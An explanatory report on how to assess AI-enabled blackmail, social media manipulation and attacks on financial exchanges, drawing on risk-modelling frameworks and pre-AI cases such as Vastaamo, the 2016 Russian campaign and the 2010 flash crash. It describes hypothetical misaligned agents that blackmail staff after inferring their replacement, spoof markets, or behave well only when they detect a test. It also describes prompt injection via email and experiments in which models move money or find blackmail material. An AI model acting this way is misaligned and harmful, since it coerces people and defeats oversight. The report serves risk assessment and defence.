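# Blackmail, social media manipulation and attacks on financial exchanges by AI: how to assess the threats

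## The three threats and how to describe them for an assessment

Extortion means demanding money or action under threat of harm, and blackmail is extortion that threatens to reveal damaging information. Manipulation on social media means using accounts, posts and private messages to change what people believe or do without their full awareness. An attack on a financial exchange is an attempt to distort prices or stop trading on a marketplace for shares, currencies and similar assets. People did all of this long before AI, but an AI system that can read and act over a network might do it more cheaply or more often, and might also do it without being asked.

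In a simple case of blackmail with AI, someone uses an image generator to make a fake intimate picture of a stranger and threatens to publish it unless the stranger pays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists this among the harms that AI-made fakes have already caused.

To manipulate social media, a few people might run several hundred accounts that pose as residents of one town, with an AI writing every post in a dispute over a new road. This is an influence operation, a covert, coordinated effort to change what an audience believes or does. If the accounts keep lasting identities, and coordinate and adapt with little human direction, they form an AI swarm.

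Spoofing on an exchange means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. For example, a trading program that already holds shares in a company might place large orders to buy more. Other traders take the orders as real demand, and the price rises. The program then sells its shares and cancels the orders. A common safeguard against sudden price swings is the circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far too fast.

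### AI agents and what they can reach

A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as email, a browser, a code runner or a trading account. The software that connects the model to its tools is called scaffolding. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) describes how it works. The scaffolding collects inputs such as emails, chat messages and files, and passes them to the model in a consistent format. It then executes the commands in the model's output and returns the results as new input. An agent that controls a keyboard and mouse can in principle do anything a remote worker can do.

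Such an agent can also act on facts that nobody stated explicitly. In an invented example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, an agent at an AI company receives lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, office gossip, and a cheerful email announcing that a new model version arrives tomorrow. The agent could infer that it is about to be replaced, even though nobody has written this. Material for blackmail tends to be scattered in the same way, across messages that reveal little individually.

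An agent's use of such facts is limited by its network access, meaning the accounts, connections and permissions through which it can read and act on outside systems. An agent that can read a mailbox but cannot send messages may find a secret but cannot threaten anyone with it, and one that receives market prices but has no trading account can suggest a crooked trade but cannot place it. Network access can also enlarge the attack surface, which is every point at which an attacker can reach and exploit a system, an organisation or a person. For example, once an agent is connected to a mailbox, anyone who can email it can put text in front of it.

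Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, tested what a model can do once it has access to an account. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the login credentials of a Facebook test account, and the model read private conversations, looked at images and sent a message to a chosen user. In another trial, they worked inside a logged-in session at a large international bank and relayed commands from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by hand. The model wired $500 in 11 clicks and 7 form entries, for about $3 in computing costs. It had enough skill for the theft, but real thieves would have lacked the second confirmation that the bank requires before it pays a new recipient.

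### Misuse and misaligned action

Misuse is harm that a person does using an AI. Misaligned action is harm that an AI does in pursuit of a goal, when nobody asked for the harm. The victim may not be able to tell them apart, but an assessor has to, because evidence about one is of little use in assessing the other.

With misuse, the intent comes from a person. Extortionists already exist, so the open question is whether AI helps them reach more victims, succeed more often or get larger payments. The useful evidence therefore compares people who have AI with people who do not, though police reports and cost estimates also help. The model's own behaviour matters mainly where it refuses to help, and a criminal can often look for a version that will not refuse.

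For misaligned action, assessors study the model's capabilities and propensities, since there is no criminal whose habits they could study. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability, roughly, as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as its behavioural tendencies. A model may be able to explain how to build a bioweapon and still decline to do so. In an assessment, propensity is how often a model takes a harmful action when it has the opportunity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats propensities as necessary for judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm, and calls the science of measuring capabilities and propensities nascent.

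The easiest way to measure a model's propensities is to ask it what it would do. One widely cited test puts a model in the role of a babysitter and has it choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such answers are a poor guide to what an agent would do. An agent receives much longer and messier input than a questionnaire provides, has many possible actions rather than two, and interacts with its surroundings over time. Its internal processing also differs. The questionnaire is also informative only if a model can and will report accurately on its own future behaviour. They concede that the gap between answers and actions is still an open empirical question, but their argument shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who cites good answers as evidence of safety.

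The alternative is to watch an agent act. A honeypot test stages a scenario that gives a model a tempting chance to do harm, to see whether the model takes it. Tests of whether a model will resort to blackmail work this way. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a more general example, the agent gets an ordinary task and a set of tools, one of which it should not use. The testers raise the pressure level by level until the agent uses the forbidden tool or the levels run out. Because the harmful tool is provided, the result reflects the agent's choice rather than its skill. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), by a team that includes psychometricians, borrows from psychology. It places models on scales from −3 to +3 instead of recording each propensity as a yes or no.

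Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can make any staged test misleading. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would still pass. Volkswagen cars passed emissions tests in this way. Engineers had programmed them to detect a test and run differently during it, and the cheat stayed hidden for years.

Some cases are hard to classify as misuse or misaligned action. Suppose an investor tells an agent to maximise profit and the agent starts spoofing. This is misuse if the investor chose the instruction hoping the agent would spoof, but misaligned action if the investor did not have spoofing in mind. In another case, an outsider hides instructions in an email, and an agent that reads it sends out private files. This is also misuse because a person intended the harm, even though the agent belonged to the victim. Often an investigator can tell the two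 apart only from the instructions that people gave the agent, which may not be available.

### Where the concern came from

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) made this a recognised subject, but it dealt only with misuse. It reported on a 2017 workshop at Oxford, and its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They considered technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and expected it to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks.

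Brundage and colleagues' central argument was that AI could do the labour that usually forces attackers to choose between scale and effectiveness. Phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to extract information or money, reaches huge numbers of people with a generic text but very rarely succeeds. Spear phishing, which uses a message written for one person, works much better but takes hours of skilled research. An AI system that can do this research, and that an attacker can copy at will, eases the trade-off. Brundage and colleagues also thought automation might make people more willing to attack, because it increases anonymity and distances attackers from their victims. Their forecasts included automated dialogue with the victims of ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the selection of targets by estimated wealth. They left open whether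 attackers or defenders would gain in the long run.

The security writer Bruce Schneier's essay *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021) brought the idea of an AI that does harm unprompted to a wider public. Schneier explicitly did not assume evil intent. He focused on reward hacking, in which an AI reaches its goal in a way that its designers neither wanted nor intended. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to learn not to bump into things learned to drive backwards, where it had no sensors to register the bumps. Schneier argued that such behaviour needs formal rules, a stated goal and quick feedback, and that finance comes close to offering all three. He predicted that an AI given the world's laws, live financial data and the goal of "maximum profit" would find loopholes that nobody knew about. He also predicted millions of text-writing bots across social media.

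Schneier expected defenders to have the advantage eventually, since they can use the same tools to patch rules and software before releasing them. He thought the danger lay in the transition. One reader commented on the essay that the flood of bots was already happening and didn't need machine learning. That objection is fair, and much of the method below is meant to address it.

### Writing a threat down

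A usable description of a threat specifies the attacker, their access, the weakness the attack exploits, and the resulting loss. "AI could crash the markets", for example, is too vague to test. The table gives an invented example of each threat for both kinds of attacker.

| Threat | Attacker | Access | Weakness exploited | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion (misuse) | Criminal group with an AI agent | A victim's hacked mailbox | Years of readable messages; fear of exposure | Payments, distress, cost of recovery |
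| Extortion (misaligned action) | A company's own email agent | Staff mail and the right to send | No one reviews messages before they leave | Coerced decisions, exposed secrets |
| Manipulation (misuse) | Political group or government | Several hundred fake accounts | Weak identity checks at sign-up | Changed beliefs, less trust in real discussion |
| Manipulation (misaligned action) | Agent told to maximise a page's reach | The page's account and private messages | A feed that promotes whatever gets reactions | Misled followers |
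| Market attack (misuse) | Trader who orders an agent to spoof | Brokerage account | Other traders' reliance on visible orders | Losses for those who traded at false prices |
| Market attack (misaligned action) | Trading agent told only to maximise profit | Brokerage account | The same reliance, plus poor supervision of orders | The same losses, and disorder if many agents react alike |

The scheme is close to the one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which describes scenarios by actor, target and vector (the type of attack). Access and weakness have their own columns here because they are what a defender can change. Murray and colleagues found that the standard categories yield 560 combinations for cyberattacks alone. They cut these down by asking which have happened before and which are realistic. For example, an amateur will not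 typically attack a well-guarded defence network.

They then put numbers on what remains. For misuse, the yearly risk is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. The chance of success breaks down further into steps. In an example of blackmail with invented figures, the attacker gets into a mailbox in 50% of attempts, finds something damaging in 20% of those mailboxes, delivers a believable threat in 90% of those cases, and collects a payment from 10% of the people threatened. The chance of success per attempt is therefore 0.9%. If AI raises the share of mailboxes in which the attacker finds something damaging from 20% to 80%, the chance becomes 3.6%, four times as high. If AI instead perfects the wording of the threat, which looks alarming in a demonstration, that step rises from 90% to 100%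 and the overall chance only from 0.9% to 1%.

Murray and colleagues point out that when experts estimate many small steps, each may imagine a different attack, so the product of their estimates doesn't describe any real one. The estimates also rely on judgement because data on harms from AI is scarce. To test whether review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is reassuring about that expert but only weak evidence that the method as a whole works.

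### The PPOu framework

Numbers like these need supporting evidence, which varies in strength. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts this evidence by the question it answers about an AI system X and a malicious use Y. PPOu stands for plausibility, performance and observed use.

Before any of that, somebody has to name Y. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking experts, studying past incidents and looking for weak points in high-risk systems. A narrow Y works best because it gives testers a specific task. They can try to "keep 200 fake accounts active for three months without the platform removing them", but "manipulate an election" is too vague to test. The framework reduces uncertainty only about uses that someone has thought of.

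**Plausibility** is whether X can do Y even once. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers act as hostile users and try to get the harmful result. One convincing fake resident or one manipulative trade in a simulated market would count as evidence, and success at a closely related harmless task may be enough. The great advantage of these tests is that developers can run them before release. A failed test is much weaker evidence, because the tester may have prompted the model badly. Researchers once improved a model's performance, for example, by adding "Take a deep breath" to the prompt. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. Failure is stronger evidence if testers have trained the model specifically for the harmful task, because a model that still fails is unlikely to succeed without that training.

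**Performance** means how well X does Y, including its reliability, its cost and how it compares with other methods. Evidence comes from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), experiments and cost models. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few percent less often. This is good evidence that AI can pass for a constituent, but weaker evidence that a campaign of such letters would change a vote. The evidence is also limited because researchers cannot ethically give a new model to a real propaganda group to see how much it helps.

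**Observed use** is evidence of whether people do Y with X in practice. AI companies can monitor their own services, journalists and independent investigators can look elsewhere, and databases can collect incidents. For each pattern of misuse, Goldstein and Sastry want to know exactly what people did, who they were and how often it happened. Expectations about misuse are often wrong. In the 1980s, US analysts feared that public encryption code would let the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals hiding their own activity. Evidence of observed use covers only what someone noticed, and this limitation is most serious for extortion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little expert consensus on how common AI-enabled extortion is, and suggests that reluctance to report may be part of the reason. Company monitoring also misses models that criminals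 download and run on their own machines.

Evidence from different stages can conflict. An attack may be plausible and work well in experiments, yet almost no one reports it. Perhaps attackers have found an easier method, are slow to adopt the tool, or are not being caught by investigators. A lack of reports is stronger evidence that an attack is rare when detection is good, so the assessor has to consider how likely anyone would have been to notice it.

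Goldstein and Sastry built the framework mainly for human uses of AI. It can be extended to misaligned action if the performance stage also covers propensity. To judge plausibility, assessors ask whether the agent could carry out the harmful act with the access it has. At the performance stage, they measure how often and how competently it does so in staged scenarios. For observed use, they look for cases in real deployments, where the records would come from the companies that run the agents.

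### Added risk

The baseline is how often a harm occurs, and how much damage it does, without AI. Added risk, which much of the literature calls marginal risk, is the harm expected with AI minus the baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for comparing the risk limits of different AI companies, bases its models of misuse on the same distinction.

Suppose 100 blackmail groups each make 50 attempts a year, with a 0.9% chance of success and $10,000 in damage per success. The baseline is 45 successes and $450,000 in damage a year. If AI lets each group make 100 attempts a year and raises the chance of success to 3.6%, there are 360 successes and $3.6 million in damage. Subtracting the baseline gives an added risk of $3.15 million a year. The harm is eight times the baseline because the number of attempts doubled and the success rate quadrupled. Separating these two factors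 matters for defence, because limits on the number of messages would address the attempts and better protection of stored mail would address the success rate.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion to the work of Murray and colleagues, gives estimates of this kind for cyberattacks. The best AI of the time was estimated to raise the expected harm in nearly all the scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by the least skilled attackers. The estimated harm fell in two scenarios, espionage by top-tier state hackers and one type of ransomware attack by mid-level groups. These decreases are odd, since attackers can choose not to use a tool that doesn't help them. They suggest that the figures are better read as organised judgement than as measurement.

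"Without AI" can also mean different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses the marginal risk of models that anyone can download, compared with the models and other technologies people already have. By that standard a new model may add almost nothing, because last year's model could already do the same. The report warns that small increases compound. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10%, the total risk grows to about 2.6 times its starting level. A regulator deciding on one release needs to compare it with what people already have, while someone asking how AI as a whole affects extortion needs to compare the present with a world without any AI.

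The broad comparison, with a world without AI, gets harder to make with time. Once most criminals use AI, nobody can observe that world, and the old figures become outdated as defences and habits change. For misaligned action, Murray and colleagues note that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI have no baseline in the usual sense, because no such AI existed before. The closest substitute is probably the human employee. Staff with access to confidential mail sometimes abuse it, so a company that replaces them with an agent exchanges that risk for the risk that the agent abuses its access.

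### What an attack is worth to the attacker

How many people will attempt an attack depends largely on whether it pays. Carlini and colleagues use a simple formula for criminals who are after money:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing the attack

Profit per victim is the average amount the attacker collects from each victim, minus the cost of turning access into money. That cost includes finding out what the victim would pay for, writing the demand and handling the payment. The number of victims is how many people or devices the attack affects. The cost of preparation covers finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it. The attacker pays this cost up front, and it stays the same regardless of the number of victims.

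That last feature explains why most attacks are so crude. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers go for popular software. They can't study each of a million victims, so ransomware suits them because it works on anyone who wants their files back. Attackers can go broad in this way, or they can go deep by putting great effort into one rich target. Ordinary people have been fairly safe from deep attacks because they are not worth the hours.

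Cheap tailoring removes that protection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group has broken into 10,000 home computers after spending $50,000 on preparation. A generic demand brings in an average of $8 per victim, which leaves a profit of $30,000 after preparation costs. A demand based on each victim's private messages would bring in $40, but paying a person to spend a day reading them would cost $200. The group would lose $160 on every victim, so it sends the generic demand. If an AI can read the messages for $2, the group makes $38 per victim before preparation costs, and its total profit after them rises to $330,000. It also needs only about 1,300 victims to break even, down from 6,250 with the generic demand, which makes less popular software worth attacking.

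In 2025, running a model often still cost too much for such attacks to be profitable. Carlini and colleagues paid $270 to have a model check 200 little-used browser extensions for security flaws. It flagged 54, of which 19 had real flaws, three of them severe. They judged that this would not yet be profitable. But they also found that OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini was better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in old emails, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. Their argument depends on models continuing to get better and cheaper.

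They also argue that AI's unreliability hardly protects anyone, since an attacker whose attempts fail 10% of the time loses only 10% of the value. This holds when failures go unnoticed. But they note elsewhere in the same work that one suspicious recipient of a clumsy phishing message can warn the original victim and ruin the whole operation. In such cases, the attacker loses far more from a mistake.

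The formula omits the risk of prison. It also measures only the attacker's gain, which can be much less than the victim's loss. For example, a hospital that pays a modest ransom may have been unable to treat patients for a week. Governments that run influence operations are mostly not after money, and a misaligned agent doesn't need to make a profit. The formula still helps assess costs in those cases, because cheaper preparation lets an attacker do more with a fixed budget.

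### Common errors

It is easy to mistake the use of AI in a crime for an effect of AI on that crime. If a gang that has sent threatening emails for years starts to draft them with a chatbot, all its crimes from then on count as "AI-enabled", even though it might have committed all of them without AI. Murray and colleagues describe a better approach by Rodriguez and others, who drew on more than 12,000 real cases of AI use in cyberattacks. Besides counting cases, they looked for bottlenecks, the steps that take up at least a tenth of an attack's total resources, and measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps.

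Another mistake is to treat ability as propensity. When Carlini and colleagues gave a model the emails of staff at the energy company Enron and asked it to describe everyone each person was writing to, it reported that one of them was having an affair. The experiment showed that the model was able to find material for blackmail, but did not test how often a model would go on to threaten someone with such material. It is also a mistake to treat propensity as ability. An agent that readily attempts to manipulate a market but fails every time has a worrying propensity, but for now it poses little danger to the market.

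Another mistake is to ignore the baseline. In 2023, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The study drew attention from policymakers and the media, but it had not checked whether the students could have found the same things with Google. Goldstein and Sastry recount that later studies, which did measure the difference, gave less clear results. For extortion, the baseline is the existing trade in ready-made ransomware tools, so the fair comparison is between a criminal with an AI and a criminal with those tools.

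## Counting what already happens without AI

Extortion has better statistics than manipulation or market attacks because its victims know they have been threatened, and some report it. In the United States, they can do so through the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, the center received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds in 2025. Reported losses were $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before.

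Extortion accounted for 89,129 of these complaints (8.8%), more than any other crime except phishing, but only $122.5 million of the losses (0.6%). The average loss per extortion complaint was about $1,400, compared with $20,699 across all complaints. The FBI's definition of extortion includes threats of violence and prosecution as well as threats of exposure, so blackmail is only part of the total.

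It is probably the largest part, though. More than 75,000 submissions in 2025 concerned sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. Most often the offender poses as someone the victim's age who wants a relationship. After obtaining a picture or video, the offender threatens to publish it unless the victim sends more. Many offenders also want money. The FBI does not state how many of these submissions it also counts as extortion, but judging by its figures, it probably counts most of them. People under 20, for example, filed 13,110 complaints about extortion and 11,316 about sextortion.

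| Age of person complaining | Sextortion complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

People under 30 filed just over half of the complaints in the table and reported about a fifth of the losses. Their low share of losses probably reflects how much money they have more than how badly the crime hurts them. Among children 17 or younger, extortion was the most common complaint, with an average loss of $91. The FBI is also investigating an online group called 764 that coerces children into harming themselves on live video, which may cost the family no money. An assessor who measures extortion only by financial losses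 will therefore miss most of the harm to young people.

The money figures are also unreliable for businesses. The FBI counts ransomware separately, and recorded 3,611 complaints and $32.3 million in losses for 2025. It warns that the loss figure is artificially low because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help. Some companies report no losses, and the total excludes cases reported directly to FBI field offices. A company that refuses to pay and spends millions rebuilding its systems can therefore appear in the data with a loss of zero.

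The year-to-year changes are also hard to interpret. Extortion complaints rose 79%, from 48,223 in 2023 to 86,415 in 2024, while chatbots and image generators were spreading. In 2025 the tools kept improving, but complaints rose only 3% and losses fell 14%. Among people over 60, complaints more than doubled in 2024 and then dropped by more than a quarter. That pattern would fit a few large waves of threatening emails better than a steady effect of technology, but the complaint counts alone cannot show which explanation is right.

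### What the AI tag measures

For 2025, the FBI also tagged 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with $893 million in losses. That is about 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses. Excluding them from both AI-related and total losses lowers the AI-related share to about 2.1%. For extortion, the FBI tagged 1,764 complaints with $2.9 million in losses, or 2.0% of extortion complaints and 2.4% of extortion losses.

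The tag means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. It can miss AI's role because victims usually see the message and not the tools behind it. Someone who receives a fluent threat cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it, and the more convincing a fake picture is, the less likely its target is to mention AI. For example, the FBI tagged only 16 ransomware complaints, with no losses, but a company that finds its files locked can rarely tell how the attackers wrote their software.

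The tag can also overstate AI's part. A victim may blame AI for a picture that someone edited by hand. Complaints about a swindler who sells shares in an imaginary AI company will mention AI even if he used none. The whole loss counts as AI-related however small AI's role was, even if a chatbot wrote only the opening message of a scam that then ran for six months by telephone. The tag also doesn't measure how much risk AI adds.

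The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with more than $8 billion in investment losses overall, and concludes that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, since the same gap would appear if most investment scammers had no need for AI. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 2.2%. The FBI did not record the tag in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to check the figure against.

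Some researchers try to correct for unreported crimes. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that online scams and crimes truly cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, about seven times the reported figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's figure, so the group seems to have multiplied everything by the same number. If so, the estimate adds no information about AI's share. One multiplier probably doesn't suit every crime, either. The FBI notes that shame, fear and confusion often keep sextortion victims from asking for help, so extortion may be more underreported than, say, the non-delivery of a parcel.

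For a rough baseline, an assessor can subtract the extortion complaints tagged as involving AI from the total. That leaves about 87,400 complaints and $120 million in losses. Some of these crimes will have involved AI that nobody noticed. A more serious problem is that the FBI counts complaints but not attempts, so its data cannot show how often a threat succeeds. For that, it helps to look at a single case in which the police could count the people threatened.

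### Vastaamo: mass blackmail before current AI

In November 2018 a hacker broke into the patient database of Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. It held the records of about 33,000 people, including notes of what they had told their therapists. Breaking in seems to have taken little skill. The blackmailer later boasted that the username and password were both "root" (Krebs on Security, 2024), and investigators found that someone had hacked the company again in 2019.

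The extortion began in the autumn of 2020. Prosecutors said the blackmailer first demanded about €370,000 in bitcoin from Vastaamo, according to Quartz's *Finnish hacker imprisoned for accessing thousands of psychotherapy records and demanding ransoms*. When the company refused, he began publishing patient records on the dark web, which people reach with anonymising software. He also wrote to the patients, demanding €200 or €500 from each.

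He made at least one large mistake. According to the charges in the Finnish judgment, Oikeus.fi's *Tuomio R23 3965*, he meant to release the records in batches of 100, but an error in a series of computer commands published all of them at once. Once the records were online, threatening to publish them gave him little leverage.

Very few people paid. Dark Reading's *Hacker Sentenced After Years of Extorting Psychotherapy Patients* reported that the district court found Aleksanteri Kivimäki guilty of 20,745 counts of attempted aggravated blackmail and 20 counts of the completed crime, a success rate of about 0.1%. If those 20 people each paid the sum demanded, he collected between €4,000 and €10,000, less than half a euro for every person he threatened. The invented example in the previous section assumed that 10% would pay, about a hundred times the rate in this case.

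The real rate may have been higher, since someone who paid to protect a secret has little reason to tell the police. The early release of the whole file, which a more careful blackmailer would have avoided, must also have weakened the threat. Still, even ten times as many payments would bring the rate only to 1%. Few blackmail threats are more serious than these were, because the secrets were real and the victims could verify that he had them.

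The harm far exceeded the money collected. The BBC's *Hacker jailed for blackmailing therapy patients* links at least one suicide to the case. Vastaamo declared bankruptcy in 2021. According to The Record's *Finland issues wanted notice for hacker behind massive psychotherapy data breach*, many of the victims were children or people in treatment for severe trauma. More than 24,000 people reported receiving demands, making this the largest criminal case in Finnish history by number of victims. Kivimäki has always denied the attack. The Court of Appeal sentenced him to nearly seven years in prison, and the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal. The police then issued a notice for his arrest because they could not find him.

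The company's former chief executive, Ville Tapio, received a suspended three-month sentence over the protection of the data, but an appeal court overturned it, according to CyberMaterial's *Court Clears Former Vastaamo CEO*. The decisive weakness was that a password anyone could guess protected a database of secrets. One person exploited it using ordinary software and sent everyone the same few demands.

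### The Russian campaign of 2016

People who read posts from fake accounts usually don't know the accounts are fake, so they don't report them. Researchers have to find the accounts before they can look for their effects. The 2016 US presidential election gave them an unusual chance to do both.

The Internet Research Agency, which had close links to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as ordinary Americans. Researchers and US investigators generally agree that it wanted to deepen political divisions and help Donald Trump, either by winning him votes or by persuading disappointed left-wing voters to stay at home or choose a third party. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users might have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years. Twitter counted 288 million views of Russian posts in roughly ten weeks around the election.

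Figures like these measure reach, which made the campaign look powerful, but a post can reach someone without changing their mind. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) looked for an effect in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, using a survey of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The polling company YouGov questioned them in April 2016 and again up to the eve of the election, and asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and checked them against the list of foreign-run accounts that Twitter had released.

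Eady and colleagues estimate that about 32 million American Twitter users could have seen at least one Russian post in the eight months before the election. Most of them would have seen it because an ordinary account they followed had reposted it. But 1% of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, alongside 106 from national news media and 35 from US politicians, but the median respondent's feed contained no Russian posts.

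The posts also went mostly to people who needed no persuading. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

Eady and colleagues then tested whether people with more exposure changed more between the surveys. They looked at views on eight policy issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, as well as respondents' general ideology and how far apart they thought the candidates were. They found no meaningful relationship. Since failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none, they also ran equivalence tests to see how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out anything above 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect. The estimates averaged around 0.05.

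The result for votes was similar. Compared with no exposure, the observed exposure was associated with a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a plausible range from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. A shift of 0.78 points could matter in a close election, since Trump won Michigan by only about 0.2 points. But the range describes Twitter users, who were roughly a fifth of American adults, so the same shift would be much smaller across the whole electorate.

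The study has limits as a baseline. Exposure to the posts was not random, so people who saw many of them may have differed from others in ways that hid an effect. The researchers knew which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read, and they relied on Twitter to identify the Russian accounts. Because so few people received most of the posts, the study provides little evidence about what would happen if undecided voters saw many such posts. It also doesn't cover Facebook or the theft and release of politicians' emails.

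Eady and colleagues add that the campaign may have done its greatest damage indirectly, by convincing Americans that it had worked and so weakening their trust in elections. This is plausible, though their data can't test it. If it is true, exaggerating the effects of an influence operation can also weaken that trust. The best-supported baseline for manipulation is a large campaign that reaches many people, but only lightly, and has no detectable effect on votes. The question for later sections is whether AI changes the reach, audience or persuasiveness of such campaigns.

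### Three shocks to markets

Markets record every trade to a fraction of a second, so it is easy to see that something went wrong, but it is surprisingly hard to agree on why. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is the standard example. Investors in US markets were already nervous about a debt crisis in Greece. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) named the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial, a Kansas firm.

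The program followed a simple rule of selling at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a rule is dangerous in a panic, because volume can rise when traders are hurriedly passing the same contracts to one another. The program would then sell faster, even if hardly anyone wanted to buy and hold.

Share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official summary reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The final report by staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US regulators for shares and futures, found that during that swing more than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from the shares' value moments before. Some shares changed hands for a penny or less and others for $100,000. The main indices closed about 3% down.

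Nobody in this account set out to harm the market, but five years later the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in suburban London, with spoofing on that day and many others. He had hired programmers to build software that placed large sell orders near the market price and kept moving them so that almost none went through. On 6 May 2010 the software ran for more than four hours in total and changed its orders over 81,000 times, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). His orders made up 20–29% of all the visible sell orders for the contract before he cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time.

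How much Sarao contributed to the crash is still debatable. He admitted adding to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which the regulators thought had helped drive buyers out of the market. But he did much the same on many other days without a crash. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) had concluded that there was "no one culprit" even before anyone knew of Sarao. It seems safest to say that his orders made a fragile market somewhat more fragile, and that the large sale then triggered the crash.

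Sarao's ordinary days may be a better guide to market manipulation than the crash. *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2016) contains the findings he admitted. His main program placed 19,888 large sell orders over about five years, and other traders filled even part of an order only 90 times. While the program was active, the price dropped on average by slightly more than one tick, the smallest amount it can move. That was enough to earn him at least $9.7 million. The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, and The London Economic reported that he was later sentenced to time served and a year's home confinement. He did this without AI, using a modified version of commercial trading software and a few clicks of a mouse.

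The hackers in the 2013 case needed even less, only control of one Twitter account. On 23 April they took over the account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as fast once the agency and the White House denied the story. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. The hackers did not have to break into an exchange, because traders, and the programs that scan the news for them, trusted the account.

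In August 2020, attackers stopped trading on New Zealand's national exchange, NZX, without moving prices. They used denial-of-service attacks, flooding the exchange's website with so much traffic that real visitors could not get through. RNZ's *FMA slams NZX over cyber attacks, says it was slow to react* (2021) reported that the exchange halted trading on four days. Listed companies publish their announcements through the exchange, and a market is hardly fair if some investors can read them and others cannot.

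The Financial Markets Authority, New Zealand's regulator, blamed the exchange as well as the attackers. It found that NZX lacked adequate technology, systems and trained staff. NZX (2021) acknowledged that it had breached its obligations in certain respects. Denial-of-service attacks are old and crude, and better preparation would probably have shortened the halt.

All three cases are famous because they were dramatic, so they are poor evidence of how often people attack markets. Prices recovered within minutes in 2010 and 2013, and the lasting losses fell on people who traded at the wrong moment. Quieter manipulation may cost more in total. Sarao kept manipulating the market for almost five years after the 2010 crash before the authorities charged him, and spoofers whom nobody catches don't appear in the data.

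### The three baselines compared

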